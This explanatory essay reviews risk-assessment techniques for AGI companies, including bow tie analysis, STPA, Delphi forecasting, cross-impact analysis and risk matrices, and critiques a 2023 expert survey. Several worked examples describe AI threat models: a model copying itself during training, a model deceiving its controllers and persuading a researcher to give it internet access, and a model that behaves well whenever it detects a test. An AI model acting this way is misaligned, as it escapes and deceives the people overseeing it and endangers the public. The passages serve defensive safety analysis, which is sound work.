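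In a manufacturing example, the event is a product that does not meet its requirements. One cause is a worker using the wrong material, and a preventive control is labeling the materials. One consequence is a dissatisfied customer, and a reactive control is inspecting products before they leave the warehouse. In a fuller version, the team also records what could weaken each control, such as labels falling off, and what keeps it working, such as training or maintenance.

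Koessler and Schuett applied bow tie analysis to a model that copies itself during training. On the left of the diagram are the possible causes. The model might have access to extra hardware or might persuade someone to provide it, so the company could restrict access for both the model and the staff. On the right are the consequences. The company might not know whether it has found every copy, and it could prepare for this with automatic searches for copies and an incident response plan.

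The diagram is easy to understand, but it shows each path from cause to consequence as a straight line and ignores interactions between controls. Controls that share a weakness therefore look like separate barriers. The team may also record only what it already knows. Since a finished diagram could help an attacker, the company may have to keep it secret. Koessler and Schuett recommended the technique as a systematic way for companies to examine their controls.

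### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA treats safety as a problem of control as well as of broken parts, because an aircraft can crash without any part having failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a Tupolev aircraft that touched down softly at a Moscow airport in a crosswind in 2012. Switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft slow down, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and increased engine power to stop more quickly. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

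The handbook explains the method using the example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The team first lists losses, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. It then lists hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground or, more specifically, that it does not slow down enough after landing. The team reverses each hazard to get a constraint. For the landing hazard, the constraint is that the aircraft must slow down at a set rate within a set time after landing.

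STPA and ICAO define hazards differently. For ICAO, a crosswind is a hazard and leaving the runway is its consequence. In STPA, leaving the runway is itself the hazard because engineers have some control over it, and the wind is part of the environment. A company that mixed the two definitions could easily list the same problem twice.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The flight crew is at the top, the brake control unit (a computer that can brake automatically) is in the middle, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. Commands go down, and feedback such as the wheel speed goes up. Each controller also has a "process model", which can be wrong. A pilot's process model is their beliefs about the aircraft, and a computer's is the information it stores.

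The team then goes through every command and looks for four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example with the automatic brake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command | The brake does not engage after landing, although the crew has armed it |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the situation | The brake engages during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brake engages too long after touchdown |
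| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

According to Leveson and Thomas, these four types are provably complete, but a team can still overlook a command or a situation in which a command would be unsafe.

Finally, the team looks for causes. The automatic brake might not engage after landing because the control unit has broken. Even a working unit might wrongly register that the aircraft has already stopped, because the wheel-speed signal can briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid system is operating. It might also miss the touchdown on a wet runway if the wheels slide over the water and turn too slowly. The team also considers correct commands that never take effect, for example because of a wiring error. It analyses people in the same way. The crew might, for example, leave a faulty control unit switched on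 because their procedures do not say to turn it off.

Koessler and Schuett suggested using STPA before training a new model, to check whether the company could keep it under control. The system would include the model, the hardware and software used to train it, and the people involved. The loss to prevent would be the model escaping human control. Engineers, managers and automatic safeguards would be the controllers, and dangerous capability evaluations would provide feedback. The team would have to consider that the model might deceive the people meant to control it. In one of their examples, long conversations with a model convince a researcher that it is conscious, and the researcher secretly gives it internet access to free it.

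The main weakness of STPA is its complexity. A team must learn new terms and may produce a very long list of unsafe actions and causes. STPA also deals with worst cases without estimating how likely they are, so the company needs another way to decide what to fix first. Koessler and Schuett only encouraged its use, which was the lowest of their three grades. They suggested starting with bow tie analysis and using STPA for complex issues.

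### A released model gives dangerous instructions

Koessler and Schuett mention a model telling a user how to build a weapon as an event for STPA, but they do not work through the example. A team at a company that has released a model could analyse such an event with the fishbone method, bow tie analysis and STPA, and would probably learn something different from each.

In a fishbone diagram, the team writes the event at the head and might use the categories "model", "testing" and "management". Under "model", the team notes that the model learned the information from its training data, because the company's check of the data missed it. Under "testing", it notes that nobody tried this type of request, because the testers ran out of time. They ran out of time because managers had set the release date before testing began, and the managers did so because a rival was about to release a model.

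By repeatedly asking "why?", the team has traced the event back to a decision made long before the user typed anything. A bow tie diagram might list only "inadequate testing" here, and an STPA team would find the decision only if it had included managers in the control structure. However, the fishbone diagram ends at the event, so it does not help the team decide what to do once a user has the instructions.

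In a bow tie diagram, the team puts the same event in the middle. The left side shows possible causes, such as a user disguising a harmful request or an update making the model less likely to refuse. The preventive controls include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and testing each update. The right side shows possible consequences, such as the user acting on the instructions or passing them on to others. The reactive controls include monitoring, suspending the user's account and alerting the authorities.

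When the team checks each line on the right, it finds that suspending the account can stop the user from getting more help, but not from sharing instructions they have already copied. If others receive those instructions before anyone can intervene, the company has no effective control against that consequence, so it may decide to put more effort into prevention. The fishbone method would not have revealed this gap, because it deals only with causes.

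For STPA, the team turns the event into a constraint: the model must not give users dangerous instructions. In the control structure, managers oversee a safety team, which can restrict what the model does. Automatic monitoring sends alerts back to the safety team. The team then considers the four types of unsafe control action:

- The safety team does not restrict the model, although it is giving dangerous instructions.
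- The safety team goes back to an earlier version of the model, which lacks a newer safeguard.
- The safety team restricts the model only after the instructions have spread.
- The safety team lifts a restriction before engineers have fixed the problem.

The safety team might, for example, lift a restriction too soon because users have found a way of asking that the monitoring does not recognise. Alerts would drop almost to zero, and the team would conclude that people had stopped trying. The monitoring would be working as designed and the team would be following its procedures, but the feedback would be misleading, as it is when the wheel-speed signal falls to zero on a moving aircraft.

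A team using a fishbone diagram could also have thought of this, and a team using a bow tie diagram could have listed it as something that weakens the monitoring. STPA makes it harder to miss because the team has to ask what information each command is based on and how that information could be wrong. However, the gap after the user has copied the instructions is easier to overlook with STPA, because the analysis concentrates on keeping the system out of a hazardous state. A careful team could still find it, since Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that limit the damage afterwards.

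### Does STPA find more causes, or different ones?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and HAZOP, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. They also argue on theoretical grounds that STPA's results can include everything the older methods would find. The older methods assume that accidents result from chains of failures, while STPA's model of accidents includes both these chains and unsafe interactions between parts that are working as intended.

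This argument is about what STPA can cover in principle. In practice, a team that spends its time on commands and feedback may overlook an ordinary broken part that an engineer checking each component would notice. Marvin Rausand and Stein Haugen write in a textbook that STPA may help to find different causes rather than additional ones. Koessler and Schuett cite them and conclude that companies should use STPA to complement other techniques.

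One direct comparison supports the textbook. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They compared an earlier STPA analysis with a new failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each component could fail. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two STPA hazards each covered two from FMEA, leaving 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found.

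Sulaman and colleagues found eight hazards only with FMEA, which shows that STPA does not always find everything that older methods find. They found another 11 only with STPA. Two of those 11 involved interactions between components, compared with none of the eight found only with FMEA. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals between components, but it lacks FMEA's score for ranking hazards.

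About five of the eight hazards found only with FMEA concerned software. Koessler and Schuett had rejected FMEA because they considered it a hardware technique, but the researchers used a version adapted for software, and it seems to have worked reasonably well. They studied only one system, though, and that system involved little human input, so the study was not a good test of STPA's ability to find human errors.

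Supporters of STPA can reply that the people using it may not have been skilled enough. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says that in published comparisons of STPA and HAZOP, the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams often have little experience. That may well be true, but if supporters can blame every missed hazard on the team, no comparison could ever be evidence against the method.

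Leveson concedes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP. The one Leveson considers best examined a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team's HAZOP led to 436 actions. The HAZOP still missed a requirement for a gas supply valve, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another expert team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve, but Leveson reports that the HAZOP had not adequately considered some other causes.

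This is better evidence than a trial with novices on a simple system, but the plant had already had a fire that the HAZOP had failed to anticipate, so the comparison was bound to reveal a weakness in HAZOP. To find out whether STPA has similar weaknesses, researchers would also need to study plants that had accidents after being analysed with STPA.

Aviation regulators have tested STPA too. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA experts, along with others from NASA, ICAO and the European and Brazilian regulators, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. Most also believed that STPA would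 have been more reliable than current practices at catching the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice.

The flaws are stronger evidence than the opinions about the 737 MAX, because participants formed those opinions after the accidents. But no second group re-examined the systems with an older method, so some of the flaws may have come to light just because someone looked again. The project did not include a full certification. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook.

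These studies provide good evidence for adding STPA to an existing assessment, but weaker evidence for replacing older methods with it. It is also unclear how much time and money STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write that it takes much less of both than traditional methods, whereas Koessler and Schuett call it time-consuming. Experience may explain part of the disagreement. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team should include an expert facilitator, who typically needs years of practice leading large STPA projects. An AGI company new to the method would have to hire a facilitator or, as Koessler and Schuett suggest, pay an outside organisation to do the analysis.

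## Techniques for estimating likelihood and judging acceptability

Koessler and Schuett chose the Delphi technique and cross-impact analysis for estimating likelihood, and checklists and risk matrices for judging acceptability. All four depend heavily on human judgement. Bow tie diagrams and STPA can reveal gaps in a company's controls, but they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or determine whether the company should accept the remaining risk.

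### The Delphi technique

In the Delphi technique, experts make forecasts separately, read each other's reasons without knowing who gave them, and then revise their answers. An organisation sends specific questions, such as what percentage of cars will be electric in ten years, to anything from a handful of experts to more than a hundred. After each round, it shares the answers and the reasoning, in full or as a summary. It stops when the experts agree or no longer change their minds, usually after two to four rounds.

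Suppose a company asks five experts how likely it is that a planned model will be able to break into well-protected computers. Four say 5%. The fifth says 40%, because she has heard that the training data include a large collection of past attacks. The average is 12%, which doesn't show her reason. In a Delphi exercise, the other four read her reason before the second round of estimates. They may raise their estimates, or one of them may reply that engineers have removed those data, in which case she will probably lower hers. In an open meeting she might have kept quiet, especially if the other four were more senior.

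Koessler and Schuett suggested using the technique before a release to estimate how likely competitors are to respond by releasing similar models. OpenAI had consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4, and they predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. A company could also ask experts before training which dangerous capabilities a model might develop, and give them the planned data and computing power, along with test results from similar models. Outside experts would need some of the company's secrets to answer well. Some will not sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company may not trust those who do with its most sensitive information.

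### How accurate Delphi forecasts are

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended the Delphi technique, partly because of its record on known quantities and near-term forecasts. Their main source was a review of experiments by Rowe and Wright (1999), *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, which counted how often Delphi groups did better than two simpler ways of combining opinions:

| Delphi compared with | Studies Delphi won | Studies Delphi lost | Ties |
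|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group procedures. A company that already has another structured way of collecting forecasts therefore has little reason to switch to Delphi.

The experiments also tested a simpler task than an AGI company would face. In 1968 RAND, the American research organisation that developed the technique, ran an extensive series of experiments in which students estimated the kind of facts found in an almanac. Discussing the questions face to face often made their estimates less accurate. That is a good reason to be careful with meetings, but these questions had known answers. Rowe and Wright warned that laboratory versions often differ from the original idea of Delphi in how expert the participants are and what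 feedback they get, and thought a well-run Delphi might do better than the laboratory results suggest. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, adds that validation studies are few and often omit the conditions needed to explain the results.

Koessler and Schuett found only one study of long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States. The participants correctly predicted whether 14 of the organisers' 18 scenarios would happen, and in those cases they got the timing right to within about one to five years. Coin tosses would get 14 or more right only about 1.5% of the time, so the participants probably knew something. But a person who expected existing trends in the profession to continue might also have scored well.

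An AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than either almanac facts or changes in a profession. Nobody has seen one, so experts have no earlier cases to reason from. They would also get little feedback on their errors. If one panel puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1% and another at 0.1%, their estimates differ by a factor of ten. But the panels also gave a safe year chances of 99% and 99.9%, so if the year passes safely, there is almost no reason to trust one more than the other.

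Sharing reasons helps experts catch mistakes that only some of them make, but not an assumption they all hold. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. A panel in 2018 could have agreed firmly on a date that its own members no longer believed five years later. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about AI risks over three rounds. They caution that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

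The strong recommendation is reasonable for questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a rival will release a model within three months or whether a new model will pass a particular test. The company can then score the forecasts and find out whose judgement to trust. When it asks about the chance of a catastrophe, it should probably give more weight to the reasons than to the final number.

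### Cross-impact analysis

Experts may give answers that are sensible separately but contradictory together. In cross-impact analysis, they estimate how likely each event is and how likely it would be if each of the other events happened. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966 to find out whether people could forecast from their ideas about how future events interact. It suits events that may happen only once, such as a particular disaster, for which there is usually no useful statistical history (Turoff and Banuls, 2011).

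An organisation lists the relevant events along both sides of a table, and experts fill in the cells with estimates. In one published example, the events were advances in the technologies needed to build a humanoid robot. Software checks whether the estimates are consistent, shows which events are closely related, and generates likely scenarios. The organisation can also change one estimate to see how much this affects the others. An AGI company could use this technique to study how releasing a model would affect its rivals' releases and funding.

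The consistency check comes from the rules of probability. Let A be "a rival releases a stronger model this year" and B be "the company releases its own new model this spring". An expert gives A a 30% chance and B a 40% chance, and thinks that A would have a 60% chance if B happened. The expert has then also fixed the chance of B if A happens:

- P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
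- P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A) = 0.24 ÷ 0.3 = 0.8

If the expert puts the chance of B given A at 50% instead of 80%, at least one of the four estimates has to change. The expert could raise the chance of A to 48%, lower the chance of B to 25%, or lower the chance of A given B to 37.5%. Any of these changes would make the estimates consistent, but the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one, and consistent estimates can still be wrong.

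The original three estimates also imply that A has only a 10% chance if B does not happen, compared with 60% if it does. The expert may not have realised how strong this connection is. Releasing the company's model could provoke the rival, or cheaper computing power could lead both companies to release models at about the same time. A causal map would be a better place to record which explanation the expert has in mind.

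Decision-makers' probability estimates generally need revising before they are consistent with each other, according to *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities*. For example, event A can't have a 30% chance if event B has a 40% chance and A given B has a 90% chance, because A and B would then happen together 36% of the time, more often than A happens at all. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the conditions that a possible set of probabilities must meet, and had misgivings about how people were using cross-impact analysis.

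In cross-impact analysis, the number of questions grows quickly with the number of events. An expert who considers ten events has to give ten separate estimates and 90 conditional ones. The software often uses Monte Carlo simulation, so its results may not account for catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett wrote that a full exercise can take several months, and they found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. They only encouraged companies to use it, starting with the companies' own staff and existing software.

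### An AI application without conditional estimates

Koessler and Schuett cited *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), as an example of cross-impact analysis applied to AI. The three researchers divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as who develops advanced AI and how quickly it improves. They listed 47 conditions across these dimensions, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact each would have. They then paired the conditions, averaged their scores, and used a computer to sort the pairs into four scenarios.

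In the scenario with the greatest impact, "Emergence", countries are in an AI arms race, and a system developed outside the West suddenly becomes far more capable than humans. Respondents rated this scenario less likely than the other three. In one of the milder scenarios, AI companies become more powerful than governments, and in another, many simple AI systems interact in ways nobody planned.

Kilian and colleagues called their method general morphological analysis, which combines conditions and discards combinations whose conditions contradict each other. They told respondents to rate each condition independently, so nobody estimated how likely one condition would be if another came about, and they calculated those relationships afterwards from the scores. Conditional estimates are the core of cross-impact analysis as Koessler and Schuett describe it, so the study is at best a loose example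 of that technique.

The averages are also hard to interpret. Respondents gave human-level AGI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive race to advanced AI a likelihood of 0.55, and Kilian and colleagues gave the pair a combined likelihood of 0.53. If these numbers are probabilities, the combined figure is impossible, because the chance of both happening cannot exceed 0.51, the chance of the less likely one. It would be about 0.28 if the two were independent. Averages may be good enough for sorting scenarios into rough groups, and the researchers did not aim to predict which future would occur. A company would need another method to estimate the risk of a given combination.

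In *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) object to versions of cross-impact analysis that do not use probabilities. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be higher than the true risk but not lower, and a score on an arbitrary scale cannot guarantee that. Koessler and Schuett likewise advised companies to ask for probabilities instead of ratings on a scale such as -3 to 3.

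### Checklists

Koessler and Schuett encouraged checklists for frequent decisions, such as whether to publish a paper, for which convening a panel of experts each time would be impractical. Each decision may add little risk, but together they can matter. A checklist can include questions about what a research project would contribute to safety and to dangerous capabilities, or whether publishing a result would help people misuse a model. It can also contain rules, such as "if the answer is yes, consult a manager", or a risk team can review the answers.

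Checklists require staff across a company to think about risk while a central team controls the questions, so they become more useful as a company grows. They are a lot of work to write, and staff may see them as a burden and fill them in without thinking. They may also miss risks that no one foresaw when writing them.

A checklist's wording determines how much thought it requires. A researcher can answer "Has the team tested the model for dangerous capabilities?" with a tick after one hurried test. "Which capabilities did the team not have time to test, and why is it safe to continue?" is harder to answer carelessly, but it takes longer and requires enough knowledge to give a useful reply. Koessler and Schuett recognised this trade-off and recommended short, simple checklists. They also wanted companies to monitor whether staff use them properly, which is sensible because completed checklists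 could easily make a company look safer than it is.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines a rating for likelihood with a rating for consequences, as in ICAO's example table for aviation. It is probably the most familiar technique on the list. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) describes matrices as the most widespread risk management tool. The paper adapts one to rank the long lists of unsafe actions that STPA produces, using electric vertical-takeoff aircraft as a case study.

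To build a risk matrix, a company divides likelihood and consequences into three to five bands each, gives every cell a priority, and decides how to handle risks at each priority level. It also has to specify the period the likelihood covers, because a 1% chance per year is very different from a 1% chance per decade. Koessler and Schuett suggested adding a "global" band above "catastrophic" and giving consequences more weight than likelihood. A global risk of medium likelihood could then get top priority, while a frequent risk with only major consequences would come second.

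They acknowledged that a company may not be able to agree whether many deaths are worse than lasting environmental damage, and that estimates of how likely either is may be highly speculative. They therefore suggested rating the sources of a catastrophe instead, such as users getting around a particular safeguard. The ratings also depend on how finely a team divides the risks. A 12% chance that someone steals a model falls in a band for risks above 10%. If the team lists theft by employees, criminals and foreign governments separately, at 4% each, all three fall below that band, although the total is still 12%.

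Koessler and Schuett proposed that when likelihood is too uncertain, a company assess its vulnerability instead, meaning how weak its defences are. A company may not know how likely a foreign government is to try to steal its model, but it can find out whether one employee could copy the model unnoticed. If so, it would rate its vulnerability as high. It can examine its controls with bow tie analysis and STPA, and may also consider where a threat comes from and how quickly harm would follow.

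This version requires information that a company can often get, but it leaves out how often the threat arises. A company could therefore spend as much on a weakness that nobody is likely to exploit as on one that attackers test every day. For some AI risks, vulnerability may also be almost as uncertain as likelihood. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the company will not know how effective its controls are.

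### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended risk matrices because they are easy to use, allow comparisons and help staff explain risks to leaders and auditors. However, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined their mathematics and found that they can rank a larger risk below a smaller one.

For example, a company might split likelihood into two bands at 10% and use a single consequence band for anything from 100 to 10,000 deaths.

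| | Chance | Likelihood band | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 9% | Low | 9,000 | 810 |
| Risk Y | 11% | High | 110 | About 12 |

Risk X is a 9% chance of 9,000 deaths, and risk Y is an 11% chance of 110 deaths. Both are in the same consequence band, so the matrix ranks them by likelihood and puts Y first, even though X has about 67 times as many expected deaths. Few people would rather face X than Y, though expected deaths are not the only way to measure risk.

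A band treats very different quantities as equal, which Cox calls range compression. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Narrower bands help, but some nearly equal risks will always fall on opposite sides of a line. Koessler and Schuett's proposed adjustments do not remove range compression. Giving consequences more weight makes no difference to X and Y, because they have the same consequence rating. A "global" band that runs from several million deaths to human extinction would cover outcomes that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

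Matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Cox writes that they can then be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. If a company had many pairs of risks like X and Y, the matrix would rank every pair wrongly, while a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly. This pattern need not hold for every list of AI risks, but Koessler and Schuett treated AI catastrophes as events of low probability and very high impact. They warned that priority ratings can lead to invalid comparisons, for instance when someone adds up two low-priority risks, but their list of limitations does not mention Cox or the possibility that a matrix ranks two risks in the wrong order.

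Prompting discussion is a fair reason to draw a risk matrix, since the discussion may be more valuable than the ratings, but it is a poor reason to let the matrix set priorities. If a company has numerical estimates of likelihood and severity, such as 9% and 9,000 deaths, it can compare the risks directly. If it does not, it cannot tell whether the matrix has ranked them in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a later critique that builds on Cox, observes that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data, which is the position of AGI companies.

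Cox wrote that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and concluded that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them. That supports a recommendation closer to "encouraged" than "strongly recommended". A company could reasonably use a matrix to present its risks, provided it records the range of estimates behind each rating and checks risks near the boundaries between ratings by hand.

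### The missing level of acceptable risk

Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, a company has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If a Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at 0.5%, the company would still have to decide whether 0.5% is too much. Similarly, someone has to choose which cells of a risk matrix are intolerable before the ratings mean anything, and someone has to define "high" if a checklist requires "high" risks to go to a manager.

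Koessler and Schuett assumed that a company had already decided how much risk is acceptable. They distinguished risk appetite, the level of risk a company is willing to take, from risk tolerance, the level it is able to bear. They considered how to set either level outside the scope of their review and left it for further research. They also noted that the process is circular, because a company needs the results of risk assessments to decide how much risk is acceptable, but needs that decision to evaluate the results.

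A company can set a provisional limit on acceptable risk and revise it as it learns more. Under ISO 31000, organisations set their criteria before they assess a risk. This order matters because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the result, with a release date approaching, can choose one that its model meets.

It is also unclear why the company should decide how much risk is acceptable. Risk appetite and tolerance make sense for an investor who risks their own money, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no say in the company's decisions. Koessler and Schuett rejected the "reasonably practicable" test from the British offshore rules, but it would at least require a company to justify leaving out any safety measure.

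*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best practice among developers is still to rely on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely harm is. Developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require. Methods for deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable remain underdeveloped, partly because it is hard to add up deaths, economic losses and violations of rights. A company also has to consider its risks together. If it accepts ten independent risks because each has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one will occur is almost 10%.

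## The 2023 expert survey and what it can show

Koessler and Schuett graded their ten techniques by their own judgement. Two months earlier, in May 2023, Schuett and six colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI had published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), which reported how far 51 experts agreed with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. The statements described practices, such as assessing risks before releasing a model, and none named any of the ten techniques. The survey is therefore evidence about whether experts want AGI companies to assess risk, but a company can't use it to choose between a bow tie diagram and STPA.

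### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The response rate of 55.4% is high for a survey about AI. The researchers first chose sectors (AGI companies, academia, civil society and a few others), then organisations, then people within them. Finally, they added individuals from elsewhere. They considered people's relevant publications and roles, and how likely they were to take part. This is a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers picked people for their knowledge instead of drawing them at random.

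The statements came from what AGI companies already did, what they had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. The average respondent answered about 45 of the 50. The median time for the whole survey was 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement, which is enough for a first reaction but not for thinking through how a practice would work.

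### What the experts agreed on

The mean rating across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with every practice except notifying other AGI companies before releasing a powerful model, and most of those who didn't agree with that one were neutral or didn't know.

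The table shows the items closest to risk management in other industries, with the least popular practice for comparison. The means exclude "I don't know" answers.

| Practice | Mean | Agreed | Didn't know | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Risk assessment before training | 1.65 | 94.1% | 0% | 51 |
| Information security standards | 1.48 | 78.4% | 13.7% | 51 |
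| Board risk committee | 1.39 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 38 |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | 86.3% | 0% | 51 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 51 |
| Notifying other AGI companies | 0.44 | 42.1% | 15.8% | 38 |

Risk assessment before deployment had the highest mean agreement. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed with it, three somewhat agreed and one was neutral. Dangerous capability evaluations had the next highest mean, at 1.88, followed by outside audits of models, restrictions on how people can use them, and red teaming.

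Enterprise risk management, a framework for managing risk across a whole company, is the practice on the list taken most directly from other industries. Respondents were much more hesitant about it than about the statement on deployment, which they overwhelmingly supported. This is odd because the two statements overlap. The deployment statement said that companies should "identify, analyze, and evaluate" risks, which are the three steps of risk assessment in ISO 31000, and the statement about enterprise risk management gave ISO 31000 as an example of a suitable framework.

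Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't know the term or the example frameworks, and wrote that they should have explained the concept more accessibly. Eight of the 13 people who answered "I don't know" worked at AGI companies, and those eight made up almost a third of the company respondents. This fits Koessler and Schuett's expectation that methods familiar to risk professionals might be new to AGI companies. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because six of the 38 people who gave an opinion were neutral and three disagreed. A general dislike of formal standards is also an unlikely reason, since a similarly worded statement about information security standards scored about half a point higher.

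The other three imported practices concern who is responsible for risk. A chief risk officer is the senior executive who manages risk, and a board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee that work. An internal audit team checks whether risk management works and reports to the board so that senior managers can't suppress its findings. Public information suggested that AGI companies had none of these at the time. All three had solid support, but their scores are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.7 for the chief risk officer and from about 1.0 to 1.5 for internal audit. By contrast, the gap between risk assessment before deployment and enterprise risk management is far too large to be due to chance.

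Respondents also suggested 50 practices missing from the list. Some, such as building realistic models of catastrophic risks and systematically forecasting future risks, resembled techniques in the July review. Others would involve the public in deciding how much risk is acceptable, a question that Koessler and Schuett left open.

### Differences between sectors

Schuett and colleagues reported that respondents from AGI companies gave the practices a higher mean rating (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), and both differences were statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues concluded that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly, which would be reassuring, since those people would have to carry them out.

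The paper's more detailed figures do not support the large gap between AGI companies and academics. Each sector's mean scores for the 50 statements average about 1.42 for AGI companies, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society.

There is probably an error in one of the significance tests too, so it would be unwise to rely on that comparison. The test takes every possible pair of ratings, one from each group, and counts how often the first is higher. With 25 people from companies and 13 from civil society each rating at most 50 statements, there can be no more than 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, but the reported count is 1,106,715.

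No single statement showed a significant difference between sectors, although some of the gaps were large:

| Practice | AGI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training if a model has dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notifying a government body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Enterprise risk management | 0.71 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Letting researchers from rival companies examine a model | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

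The first two rows suggest that company staff dislike practices that could stop or delay their work, but the last row suggests otherwise, because letting rivals examine a model before release could also cause delays. Chance could account for much of the pattern, since these figures include only 11 people each from academia and civil society, and fewer still for the optional statements.

### Who answered

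About half of the respondents, 25 of 51, worked at AGI companies. Of the 33 people who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, so one company may have strongly influenced the averages. None of the 33 gave an affiliation in aviation or nuclear power. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had strongly favored people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and probably people they knew. They suggested that later surveys include safety engineers and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

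For the transfer of risk practices, that omission matters more than the small number of respondents. Someone who has worked under a chief risk officer or an internal audit team may know when they are useful and when managers ignore them. Most respondents could judge only whether the idea sounded right for an AGI company. Safety engineers might have rated enterprise risk management higher or lower because they know it.

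The sample probably also made the agreement look stronger than it would be among AI experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. It did not test whether learning about safety makes people more concerned, and it is just as plausible that people who are not worried have little reason to read about the subject. Either way, a survey of AI safety specialists will mostly reach people who already think the risks are serious.

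Non-response matters less for the most popular practices. If all 41 people who did not reply had opposed risk assessment before deployment, 50 of the 92 people the researchers invited as leading experts, or 54%, would still have supported it. The same calculation for enterprise risk management gives 29 of 92, or 32%, so the survey cannot show that most of those invited supported it.

### Agreement in the abstract

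Schuett and colleagues thought the general wording had probably raised agreement, and described the result as "a feature, not a bug". They believed a survey could identify practices with broad support, which others could then work out in detail and turn into standards or law. They deliberately left out how a company should carry out each practice. They also didn't specify when, so one respondent might have been thinking of the next year and another of the period just before AGI.

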